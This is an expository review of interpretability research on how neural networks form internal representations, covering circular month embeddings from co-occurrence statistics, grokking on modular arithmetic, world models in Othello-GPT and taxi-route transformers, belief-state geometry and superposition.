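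cos(30° · n(m + g)) + cos(30° · n(m − g)) = 2 cos(30° · ng) · cos(30° · nm).

The right-hand side is the value the month already had, times a factor that is the same for every month. Adding up all the gaps, the table returns the original wave times

λ_n = c(0) + 2[c(1) cos(30° · n) + … + c(5) cos(150° · n)] + c(6) cos(180° · n).

So the wave is an eigenvector. The same steps work for the sine, with the same λ_n, and the waves therefore come in pairs.

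As an example, let c be 1 for a month with itself and halve with each further month of distance. The eigenvalues are then 2.95 for *n* = 0, 1.98 for *n* = 1, 0.98 for *n* = 2 and 0.61 for *n* = 3. The wave with *n* = 0 gives every month the same value and vanishes once one subtracts the average. The leading pair is then the cosine and sine with one cycle per year, which put month *m* at

(0.575 cos(30° · m), 0.575 sin(30° · m)).

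These twelve points are evenly spaced on a circle. The next pair goes around twice per year. In three dimensions, it bends the circle up and down into a saddle shape that researchers had already noticed in language models.

The symmetry explains the waves but not their order. The slowest wave comes first because co-occurrence falls off smoothly with distance. If months half a year apart co-occurred most often, waves with an even number of cycles would come first, and January and July would fall on the same point.

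Karkada and colleagues checked the assumption on 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia. The entries for the months do depend mainly on the gap between months and fall off roughly exponentially, except for each month's entry with itself. The word vectors for all the months except "May", which is also a verb, form the predicted circle. The theory predicts the relative sizes of the waves well but usually misses their absolute size. One reason is that the derivation assumes the table has no negative eigenvalues, but about half of the real table's eigenvalues are negative.

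### Years, places and language models

Years do not wrap around, so with exponential decay the eigenvectors are still waves but no longer complete a whole number of cycles over the period. The first separates early years from late ones, and the second separates the middle years from both ends, so together they trace an open, horseshoe-shaped curve. The vectors for 1700 to 2020 follow this curve, with kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has so many articles about those years that they break the symmetry.

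The waves also explain why a linear probe can read a year or a latitude from a model's activations. A weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, and each faster wave improves the fit. For years, the theory predicts that the best probe using the *r* strongest components has a squared error of about 1/r. For places, which need two coordinates, the error shrinks only as 1/√r. With Wikipedia vectors for the years 1900 to 2020, the error matched the predicted rate on the years used to fit the probe. A successful probe for latitude may be combining several waves, so it is not evidence that the network has one separate quantity for latitude.

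The 48 contiguous US states are unevenly spaced, so the researchers computed the modes numerically from a model in which only distance matters. The strongest modes vary slowly across the map. Judging by eye, the researchers found similar patterns in word vectors, a text-embedding model and the language model Gemma 2 2B.

Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and recorded its activations at the last token. The months formed a circle and the years a curve, close to what the word statistics predict. Tokenization also affected the activations. Gemma reads numbers digit by digit, so 1735 and 1835 had similar activations, and its strongest mode for the states separated names like New York and West Virginia from names that are a single token. These tests compare shapes without intervening on the model, so they do not show that Gemma uses the circle,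 though the paper cites other work in which language models do arithmetic with such waves.

### Removing the direct evidence

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle depends on sentences that mention two months. They set every month–month entry in the table to the value for unrelated words, then computed vectors with 1,000 numbers for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products came close to the original values of the replaced entries.

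Many other words are also seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. Suppose each seasonal word becomes more frequent around a particular time of year. Then the PMI of any two such words depends only on the distance between their peak times, and the table for all of them is circulant. The strength of its leading waves grows in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while blanking out the entries for pairs of months changes only 144 entries, however large the vocabulary is. With enough seasonal words, the change hardly disturbs the leading waves, which still determine the positions of the months.

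Ten seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, were not. Compression also matters, because vectors with as many numbers as there are words could reproduce the blanks. Analogies also survive the removal of all the word pairs involved.

This makes it harder to control what a model learns, because deleting the statements of a relation may not keep the model from learning it if many other words depend on the same underlying variable. However, the experiment altered a table for word vectors, not the training text of a language model, so it doesn't establish how far the result applies to language models.

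### From word counts to a family tree

In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) apply the same reasoning to "is-a" relations. They take these relations from WordNet, a hand-built ontology that links each noun to more general ones, and measure the distance between two words by the number of links between them. On average, how often two words occur together, relative to chance, falls roughly exponentially with this distance.

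Consider *organism*, with *plant* and *animal* below it, *flower* and *tree* below *plant*, and *bird* and *fish* below *animal*. If the table depends only on distance, exchanging the two branches below any word leaves it unchanged. One can therefore choose eigenvectors of two kinds. Some give all words on the same level the same value, and others give opposite values to the two branches below one word and zero to everything outside them. Nava and Wyart prove that the splits higher in the tree are at least as strong as those lower down. With the decay they fitted for this example, 1.967 · e^(−1.235d) at distance *d*, the four largest eigenvalues are

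- 3.5 for what all seven words share,
- 2.7 for plants versus animals,
- 1.8 each for bird versus fish and flower versus tree.

This is the same order as in the living-things network. A teacher supplied that network with the properties of each species, whereas the only input here is which words occur near each other.

The prediction was tested on many 15-word trees sampled from WordNet. In word2vec-style vectors and in the output vectors of Gemma 2B (used to score each possible next token), the strongest modes matched the predicted ones far better than they did after the words were randomly shuffled. The match holds in aggregate, but individual word pairs scatter widely around the average decay.

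Kiho Park and colleagues had earlier found that a language model's vector for *bird* is roughly its vector for *animal* plus a part at right angles to it. They explained this arrangement by its function, which is to let a model switch from bird to fish without changing whether the text is about an animal. Nava and Wyart obtained nearly the same angles from the fitted decay curve alone, without a language model, so the right angles are not evidence of a mechanism built for handling hierarchies. They also concluded that function does not drive the geometry, but their experiment does not establish this. It shows that statistics are enough to produce the angles, which does not rule out that usefulness also plays a part in a language model.

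### How much comes from training itself

In these word-vector models, the data determine which directions are available, and training determines how many of them the vectors contain at a given time. Stopping a large model early gives the same result as fully training one with shorter vectors. The objective also matters, since the squared-error fit to PMI uses the same counts but performs poorly.

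*On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) extends the idea to models that predict the next word from everything before it. It uses a table with a row for each word and a column for each context, which records only whether the word ever follows that context. The table's modes again act as concepts, and the model learns the strongest first. But the analysis treats each context's vector as freely adjustable, regardless of the words in the context, so two contexts can become similar only by sharing next words.

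Almost every passage of a few hundred words is unique and has exactly one continuation in the training data. This is a serious problem for long contexts, because theory predicts that training on such data ends in neural collapse, where examples with the same label end up at a single point and the points for different labels are all equally far apart. An image classifier in this state places cars as far from trucks as from dogs, and a language model would likewise not represent any similarity between meanings.

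*Beyond Co-occurence*, an ICLR 2026 study, raised this puzzle and found that similarity still appears early in training. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, followed the process in three invented languages. In the simplest, each of 800 inputs has a unique number, a shade such as "dark red" and a shape such as "small circle". The answer is one of eight labels, such as RED_CIRCLE, and nothing in the labels indicates that RED_CIRCLE has more in common with RED_SQUARE than with BLUE_STAR.

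After 30 passes through the data, the activations of small transformers nonetheless reflected how many attributes two inputs shared, with a correlation close to 1 in some models. By 10,000 passes, this pattern had weakened and the activations had moved towards collapse. The largest models showed both the strongest early pattern and the most collapse later, so the early pattern was not a side effect of too little capacity. Models trained on the other two languages, one with simple sentences and one with nested phrases, changed in the same way, although traces of the early pattern remained at the end, most clearly in narrow models trained on nested phrases.

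A simplified model shows where the similarity comes from. It adds up the vectors of the input words and scales the sum to length one. Red circles and red squares have different labels, but both contain "dark red", so each update to that word's vector moves the activations of both groups. Zhao and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the starting weights, the first training step shifts the activations towards the shared attributes, but the loss is lowest in the collapsed state. Without the scaling step, the model keeps the meaningful arrangement permanently.

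So the similarities are in the inputs rather than the labels, and the path of training makes them visible. Whether a finished model still has them depends on when training stops. Real language models may be more likely to keep them, because they see most of their text only once or a few times, while these small models saw every example thousands of times. Zhao and colleagues leave open what happens with fresh data. They also note that short contexts recur with different next words, which might give a language model its first similarities by the older mechanism.

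### Meaning that depends on context

A table of word pairs has one row for "May", whether it means the month or the verb, and the same entries for "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". Transformers can distinguish both the two meanings and the two sentences. When Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma the word "May" alone, its representation stayed off the circle of months in every layer. When "May" followed "The month of the year is", its representation moved towards its proper place on the circle from layer to layer. Their theory doesn't explain this movement, and Nava and Wyart left ambiguous words out of their trees.

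*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) derives the weights early in training for a transformer that has attention but no feed-forward layers. Three statistics of the text determine these weights: which word follows which, which words tend to have the same predecessors, and which words occur anywhere earlier in the passage. After *s* steps of size η, the output weights have grown in proportion to sη, the weights that carry information between positions roughly as (sη)², and those that control where the model attends roughly as (sη)⁴. While sη is small, the model is therefore mostly a table of word pairs, and attention patterns develop last. The proof covers only this early phase, when all layers still have the same form. In experiments the formulas remained a good match for longer, but the layers then began to differ. Resolving an ambiguous word over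 several layers requires such differences.

*What Arranges Features in Activation Space*, a 2026 ICML study, starts from context instead of word pairs. It treats text as the output of a process with hidden states. To predict well, a model needs to represent how likely each hidden state is, given the text so far, and the type of process determines the geometry of these probabilities. Such an account can in principle give "May" a different position in every sentence, but it requires knowing the process that generates the data. The study therefore used synthetic datasets generated by processes the researchers had specified.

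## Experiments on small networks with known answers

Nobody knows the full process that generates human text, so nobody can say exactly what a perfect model of it would represent. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing the rules of a small artificial world, generating examples from them, and training a network on some of the examples. Because they know both the correct answer for every input and the structure behind the answers, they can look for that structure in the network's weights and activations. A network that answers correctly may have learned the structure, memorised its examples, or combined rules of thumb that usually work.

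### Delayed success at arithmetic

Arithmetic modulo *p* keeps only the remainder after dividing by *p*, as on a clock. For example, 9 + 5 is 2 modulo 12. In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small transformers on part of the table for such an operation and tested them on the rest. Each number was a separate symbol, so the input didn't show that 5 comes after 4.

A network trained on half the table for division modulo 97 reached nearly perfect accuracy on that half within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half improved very little until about 100,000 steps and became nearly perfect only after close to a million. The researchers called this delayed generalisation grokking.

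The length of the delay depends on the amount of data. When the network trained on around 25 to 30 per cent of the table for an operation that combines rearrangements of five objects, removing one more percentage point made it take 40 to 50 per cent longer to generalise. With much larger training sets, the two accuracies rose more or less together. Weight decay, the steady shrinking of all weights that Hinton used in the family-tree network, let the network generalise from less than half as many examples as most other changes to the training procedure did. On some operations, the network never generalised in the time allowed. Given 95 per cent of the table for x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it only memorised the examples, even though the rule is short.

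### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network learned to place the numbers around circles and add them by adding angles. Adding 113 to a number returns it to the same point on each circle, so adding angles gives the sum modulo 113.

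A smaller case, 5 + 4 modulo 7, shows how this works. The right answer is 2. If the seven numbers are evenly spaced around a circle, each step is 51.4°, so 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. The angles add up to 462.9°, which is the same direction as 102.9°, the position of 2. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and combines the angles of *a* and *b* with two identities from school trigonometry:

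cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Here *w* is 2πk/7, where the frequency *k* is the number of times the numbers 0 to 6 wind around the circle. For each of several frequencies, the network then gives each candidate answer *c* the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 if *c* is right. It adds up each candidate's scores.

| Candidate answer | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
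|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

Every wrong answer scores −0.5 because its cosines for *k* = 0 to 6 are the horizontal positions of seven evenly spaced points on a circle, which add up to zero. The cosine for *k* = 0 is 1, so the other six add up to −1. Those six form three equal pairs, and the score includes one cosine from each pair, which gives −0.5. With only the first frequency, the answers 1 and 3 would score 0.62, not far below the right answer's score of 1. Using several frequencies widens the gap.

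The network trained modulo 113 used five of the 56 available frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Only the right answer has all five cosines at their peak, although with so few frequencies the wrong answers do not all get the same score. A formula with these five frequencies accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the network's scores.

The formula implies that the output depends on only ten directions in the hidden activations, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. When Nanda and colleagues removed these ten directions, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing all 113 answers with equal probability. When they kept these directions and removed everything else, the loss fell to half its original value. The network therefore uses the circles, and the rest of its activity slightly interferes with the calculation.

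Researchers can miss such an algorithm if they choose the wrong description, so failing to find a structure is weak evidence that a network lacks one. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that multiplication modulo a prime uses the same few clean frequencies as addition when the numbers are ordered by exponent. It had long seemed to require a messier method, because activity appeared to be spread over all frequencies when the numbers were ordered by size. The exponents turn multiplication into addition. For example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3 modulo 7. Since 5 is 3⁵ and 4 is 3⁴, one can multiply them by adding the exponents to get 9. This is equivalent to 3 because the powers repeat after six steps, and 3³ is 6, the remainder when 20 is divided by 7. Power and colleagues had already pointed out that addition and multiplication are the same task for a network that sees only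 unrelated symbols.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports periodic features and the same trigonometric identities in a model that gives its answers as images. However, training does not always produce the circle method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which different training settings led to different mechanisms for addition.

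### What changed before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could measure how much the network had relied on them at different points in training. Their restricted loss is the loss when only these frequencies contribute to the output. Their excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when these frequencies are removed.

For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised the training examples and performed well on them even without the five frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall as the network moved from memorised answers to the circle method. The ordinary training and test losses stayed flat during this shift. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, the remains of the memorised solution disappeared and the test loss suddenly dropped.

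Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay. When the training loss is close to zero, it has little effect on the weights, but weight decay keeps shrinking them. The circle method gives the same answers as memorisation with smaller weights, so the network gradually switches to it. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation (techniques that discourage complicated solutions). But weight decay cannot be necessary in all cases, because Power and colleagues' million-step division run grokked without it.

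Restricted and excluded loss help explain the jump but could not have been used as a warning, because calculating them requires knowing which frequencies the finished network will use. Nanda and colleagues also had no way to predict when the jump would come.

In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) used measures that do not require knowing the algorithm. They divided each network into its last layer, the readout, and everything before it, the encoder. At each stage they fitted a new linear probe to the encoder's output and compared it with the network's own readout. They also measured how well inputs with different answers stay separable when their activations are projected onto fewer dimensions. In modular addition and two other tasks, the encoder improved gradually long before test accuracy rose. Meanwhile, the readout adapted to the training examples faster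 than the encoder could develop features that generalise.

In these experiments, the hidden layers were changing slowly all along. This counts against an earlier explanation, in which grokking is a switch from lazy training, where the hidden layers barely change, to rich training.

A late jump in accuracy does not always mean that a network has found an algorithm. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking in tasks with images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic tasks. Chou and colleagues re-examined the image task, which used handwritten digits, and concluded that the unusual training setup had first damaged the representation and misaligned the readout, so the later rise in accuracy was an artefact.

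### From a tree of cases to a finite machine

In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained recurrent networks on the streaming parity task, in which a network reads a string of zeros and ones and must output 0 if the number of ones so far is even and 1 if it is odd. The strings can be any length, so the number of possible inputs is unlimited, whereas a table for addition modulo 113 has a fixed number of entries and a network can at best fill in the missing ones. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and updates a single list of hidden activations, its state, by applying the same weights at every step.

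The network was trained on all strings of up to ten symbols. It also gave correct answers on strings of up to 10,000 symbols, although errors on strings longer than ten would not have affected the training loss.

To see how this happened, van Rossem and Saxe drew a diagram of the network after each pass through the data. Each point was a distinct hidden state, and arrows showed which state the network would move to after reading a 0 or a 1. At first the network memorised the training strings, and the diagram grew into a tree with a separate branch for each one. Around the time the training loss reached zero, states began to merge, until the diagram became a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states and a fixed rule for moving between them. Since every arrow now led to an existing state, the network could handle strings of any length.

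Merging happens because nearby states produce similar outputs. Suppose two strings both contain an even number of ones, and the network already handles one of them correctly. Moving the other string's state towards the first then improves its output as well. Training can therefore reduce the loss by bringing the two states together, without any weight decay or noise. In a simplified model of two nearby states, van Rossem and Saxe derived approximate conditions for a complete merger. The two strings must require the same outputs after every continuation in the training data, and

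C < N · G^(n − m).

N is the number of continuations in the data, *m* is the length of the shorter string, and *n* is the length of the shortest continuation. C is a constant that depends on the architecture. G is the average factor by which one step of the untrained network shrinks the distance between two states. Smaller starting weights make G smaller. If *n* is 0 and G is 0.5, each extra symbol in the strings doubles the right-hand side, so the states of long strings merge first.

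The experiments agreed with this. All 103,460 pairs of states that merged required the same future outputs. When the researchers varied the amount of data and the size of the starting weights, accuracy on strings of 100 symbols jumped from 50 to 100 per cent at a sharp boundary. Networks on both sides of the boundary fitted the training data, but those with 50 per cent accuracy had memorised a tree, while those with 100 per cent had found a finite-state machine.

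The finished machine had many more states than the two it needed, because short strings and states that never came close to each other did not merge, but it computed the same function as the two-state machine. The theory applies less well to transformers, which do not repeat the same step for each symbol. A transformer trained on modular subtraction showed merging in its attention patterns but not in its hidden activations. Van Rossem and Saxe also cite earlier work in which transformers failed to generalize parity to arbitrary lengths.

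### The board inside Othello-GPT

In arithmetic and parity, the training data include the answers to the task. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) tested whether a network can also learn about something its data never show. They trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on records of the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The network was trained to predict the next move from lists of earlier moves, such as "C5, D6", without being given the board or the rules.

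After the network was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal in only 0.01 per cent of cases, compared with 93 per cent before training. Memorisation cannot explain this, because a second network still made illegal predictions in only 0.02 per cent of cases after training without any game that began with a particular opening move, which excluded a quarter of all possible games.

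Li and colleagues then fitted probes to read the content of each square from the activations. Linear probes did poorly, with error rates of 20 per cent or more, compared with 47 per cent for always guessing "empty". Probes with a hidden layer had an error rate of 1.7 per cent. The same kind of probe had an error rate of 25 per cent on an untrained network, so the probes were not working out the board by themselves.

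To find out whether the network used this board, the researchers changed the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, then compared the predicted moves with those legal on the altered board. The change reduced the average number of errors per position, counting both missing and illegal moves, from 2.68 to 0.12. Errors fell similarly, from 2.59 to 0.06, for boards that cannot arise in a real game. The family-tree network lacked this kind of evidence, which comes from changing a representation and measuring the effect on the output.

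*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explains why the linear probes had failed. Li and colleagues had trained them to classify each square as black, white or empty, but the network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Linear probes for mine, yours and empty reached 99.6 per cent accuracy, against 75 per cent for black, white and empty.

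A disc's colour depends on both whose turn it is and whether the disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"). If mine is +1 and yours is −1, and black's turn is +1 and white's is −1, a disc is black exactly when the product of the two numbers is +1. No weighted sum of the two numbers can separate black discs from white ones, so a linear probe cannot read the colour from them.

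Representing discs as mine and yours suits the task because the rule for legal moves is then the same for both players, whereas black and white would require two versions. A person writing an ontology for Othello would probably have started with the colours, much as a designer of the family-tree network would have started with sex. Using mine and yours also made interventions simpler. Adding a "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10 per position, which was about as good as the earlier, more complicated method.

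### Beliefs about hidden states

The moves of an Othello game determine the board completely, but in most settings the observations leave the underlying state uncertain, and a good predictor has to track how likely each possibility is. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) studied transformers trained on data from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves at random between a few hidden states and emits a token with each move. An observer who knows the model but sees only the tokens can assign a probability to each hidden state, and these probabilities form the observer's belief state.

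One of their examples is a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. Before seeing anything, an observer gives each of the three positions in the cycle a probability of one third. If the first token is 0, it was either the fixed 0 or a random bit that happened to be 0, and the first is twice as likely. If the next token is 1, only the first possibility remains, so the observer knows that a random bit comes next. In general, if the row of numbers η is the current belief, the new belief after token *x* is

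η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where the table T⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probability of emitting *x* while moving from each state to each other state, and **1** is a column of ones. The denominator is the total probability of *x*, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Two different beliefs can lead to the same prediction for the next token. After "01", the next token is a random bit. After "10", it is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1, so the chance of a 0 is one half in both cases. The token after that is certain to be 0 in the first case but has a one-in-four chance of being 0 in the second. A network that kept only its prediction for the next token would lose this distinction.

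For a process with three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle. In the main experiment, the points that can occur form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. Shai and colleagues computed this fractal in advance from the process alone. They then used regression to look for a plane in the 64-dimensional activations of a trained transformer that would match it, and found one. The fractal appeared gradually during training. When they fitted the plane on 20 per cent of the inputs, the fractal also appeared in the rest. When they shuffled which input belonged to which belief, the pattern collapsed to a point, so the regression alone did not produce the fractal.

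In a second process, two random bits are followed by a third that depends on both, and many different beliefs lead to the same next-token prediction. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The representation of beliefs was spread over several layers and was not fully present in the last one, where the network only has to predict the next token. All these results come from probes, so they establish that the beliefs can be read from the network's representations but not that the network uses them.

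Later work examines how transformers produce and organise such beliefs. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) derives how the attention mechanism alters the ideal updates. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), five hidden processes jointly generated each token. They were only conditionally independent, meaning independent given certain other information. A single belief about all five would need 242 dimensions, but separate beliefs would need only 10 in total, and the transformer converged to the smaller form. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports separate linear representations for the beliefs of two agents that influence each other.

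### Good predictions from an incoherent map

Two studies led by Keyon Vafa reached much less encouraging conclusions. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi trips in Manhattan. Each example gave a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "north, east". A map of 4,580 intersections determined which turns were legal. The trained networks nearly always proposed a legal turn, and a linear probe identified the current intersection in more than 90 per cent of cases. One network, trained on shortest routes, found the shortest route for 97 per cent of new trips.

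These networks passed the usual tests of whether they had learned the map, but Vafa and colleagues argue that those tests are too easy. One example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, in which players continue until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, will make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

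They therefore compared whole continuations rather than single steps. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, a network with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after both. If two routes lead to different places, some continuation should be possible after one but not the other. The network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 out of 1 on the first test. On the second, it recognised only 20 per cent of the continuations that are possible from one place but not the other.

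The researchers also drew a map from a network's routes, and it contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. Routes from the true map with the same rate of random errors produced a much better drawing, so occasional errors do not explain the result. The incoherence also had practical effects. When the researchers replaced 1 per cent of the shortest-route network's turns with random legal ones, the share of valid trips fell from 99 to 69 per cent. Replacing 10 per cent of the turns reduced it to 8 per cent.

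In the second study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on the simulated orbits of planets in 10 million solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. For five different samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas, all nonsensical. One was a cosine of a cosine of a mass and did not include distance. The same procedure recovered the correct law from a comparison model that received the masses, positions and velocities directly.

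Missing information may explain part of this failure. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but its orbit hardly depends on that mass when its sun is far heavier, and the simulation left out the pull of planets on one another. The comparison model was given the mass, whereas the transformer would have had to infer it from a tiny wobble of the sun. Coordinates were rounded to about 0.014 of the distance between the Earth and the Sun, more than the wobble Jupiter causes. But missing masses would not explain why none of the five formulas contained the inverse square of the distance, since the distance could be calculated from the network's input. The result is good evidence that accurate predictions of orbits need not come with a reusable concept of force, and weaker evidence about what a network could learn from richer data.

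The same paper also tested Othello models, with results that seem at first to contradict the earlier findings. Vafa and colleagues assigned each board position a random label, fine-tuned a network on a few examples and checked whether different games leading to the same board received the same label. A transformer trained on Othello scored no better than an untrained one (0.70 against 0.71, where 1 is perfect). Other networks, fine-tuned to output the board itself, often got squares wrong, but their incorrect boards frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true ones, so the networks had recovered "enough of" the board to do the task they were trained for.

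The interventions on Othello-GPT showed that the network uses its representation of the board to predict legal moves, and the later experiments showed that fine-tuning on another task does not automatically make use of that representation. These results are compatible, but researchers still disagree about which matters more. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) treats the Othello results as evidence that language models learn the rules of a system rather than merely memorising patterns. In the physics paper, Vafa and colleagues cite two 2024 studies that describe the internal workings of models trained on Othello and mathematics as "bags of heuristics".

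### What favours a coherent model

Variety in the training data seems to matter most. Vafa and colleagues trained one taxi network on the shortest routes through Manhattan and another on random walks. The random-walk network scored 0.50 on recognising that two routes lead to the same place, compared with 0.10 for the other, and it was almost perfect at telling different places apart. Even when random detours replaced half of its turns, 97 per cent of its trips remained valid. The two original Othello networks differed in the same way. The one trained on random games passed the tests for a coherent board, while the one trained on championship games failed them and broke down as soon as the researchers forced unusual moves on it.

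The varied datasets were also much larger, with 91 million random walks against 2.9 million shortest routes, so size could be the cause. But a third taxi network, trained on 31 million routes that were the shortest under slightly altered street lengths, did no better than the first. This makes size a less likely explanation, although the third network was also much bigger. Sensible drivers never take most of the possible turns, so training on their routes does not penalise a network for being wrong about those turns. Expert data may therefore be worse than random data for learning how a world works, even if they are better for learning how to act in it. Variety alone was not enough, since the random-walk network still failed the first test half the time.

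The objective also limits what a network learns, since training does little to preserve distinctions that do not affect the loss. A belief about a hidden state affects the prediction of many later tokens, so tracking it exactly lowers the loss. Two Othello boards with the same legal moves require the same next prediction, so confusing them adds little to the loss.

Architecture can help by ruling out piecemeal solutions. Recurrent networks, which must apply the same rule at every step, learned a general method for parity. In another experiment by Vafa and colleagues, networks followed a walker along a line of up to five positions, and the transformer consistently captured the positions less well than recurrent and related designs. The same paper cites Lemos and colleagues (2023), who built Newton's laws of motion into a network that did then recover his law of gravity from orbits. In this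 partial return to hand-specified knowledge, people supply the general form and training fills in the rest.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to large language models. Unlike language models, the networks that grokked saw the same few thousand examples thousands of times. Each small network also learned a single task, often from data that covered a large part of it. A language model learns many tasks at once, with plenty of data for some and very little for others, so it could have a coherent model of one subject and a patchwork for another. Nanda and colleagues add that their analysis of addition took a lot of manual work and that their measures apply only to that task.

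Even a small network can combine the two kinds of solution. Late in a game, Othello-GPT often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where its representation of the board is complete. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it has learned shortcuts for crowded boards, where most empty squares are legal moves anyway. But changing the represented board still changed its predictions in these positions, with only 0.11 errors on average, so the network appears to use both the board and the shortcuts.

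The taxi paper includes one direct test of large language models, on puzzles about the seating order of three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the full order. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers about which further statements were possible, and it scored only 0.21 out of 1 for consistency. The test was run in 2024, and models have become far more capable since. However, the test requires a complete list of possible states and rules, which is available for these seating puzzles but not for most of the knowledge in a language model.

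## What is found inside finished models

Researchers who examine a finished language model must first decide which parts to treat as units of knowledge. Neurons, the model's individual hidden units, are one candidate, since Hinton could read nationality directly off one unit of his family-tree network. But some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. In 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described one in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If most neurons are like this, either the model stores its knowledge in some other unit, or people have misunderstood what its neurons respond to.

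### More features than neurons

Most of the field adopted superposition as the explanation for neurons that appear to have many meanings. This is the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons by letting features share neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) made the case for it. A layer with 1,000 neurons has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but two random directions in that space are typically close to right angles, with a cosine of about 0.03. A network can therefore give many thousands of features a direction each, with only slight interference between them. The interference does little harm if few features are present at the same time. Each neuron contributes to many of the directions, so it appears to have many meanings.

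To find out whether training produces such packing, Elhage and colleagues had a small network compress a list of feature strengths x into a shorter list h and then recover it:

h = Wx  and  x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

The loss was the squared difference between x and x̂, with more weight on important features. The experimenters controlled how often each feature was present.

Two features can share one hidden number, h = x₁ − x₂, if the network recovers the first as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). Recovery is perfect when only one feature is present. If both are present, with strengths 0.8 and 0.5, then h is 0.3 and the network recovers 0.3 and 0. The alternative is to store the first feature exactly and always guess the average for the second. Suppose each feature is present independently with probability p, and its strength when present is uniformly distributed from 0 to 1. The average squared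 error, summed over both features, is then p²/3 for sharing and p/3 − p²/4 for the alternative. At p = 0.1 these are 0.003 and 0.031, so sharing is far better. At p = 1 they are 0.33 and 0.08, so sharing is worse. Sharing needs the ReLU because, without it, the first feature on its own would produce a negative value for the absent second feature.

Trained networks behaved the same way. A network with two hidden numbers and five features to store kept only the two most important features when all five were always present. When the features were rarer, it stored four as two opposite pairs, and when they were rarer still, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains a larger version, with 400 features and 30 neurons, for general readers.

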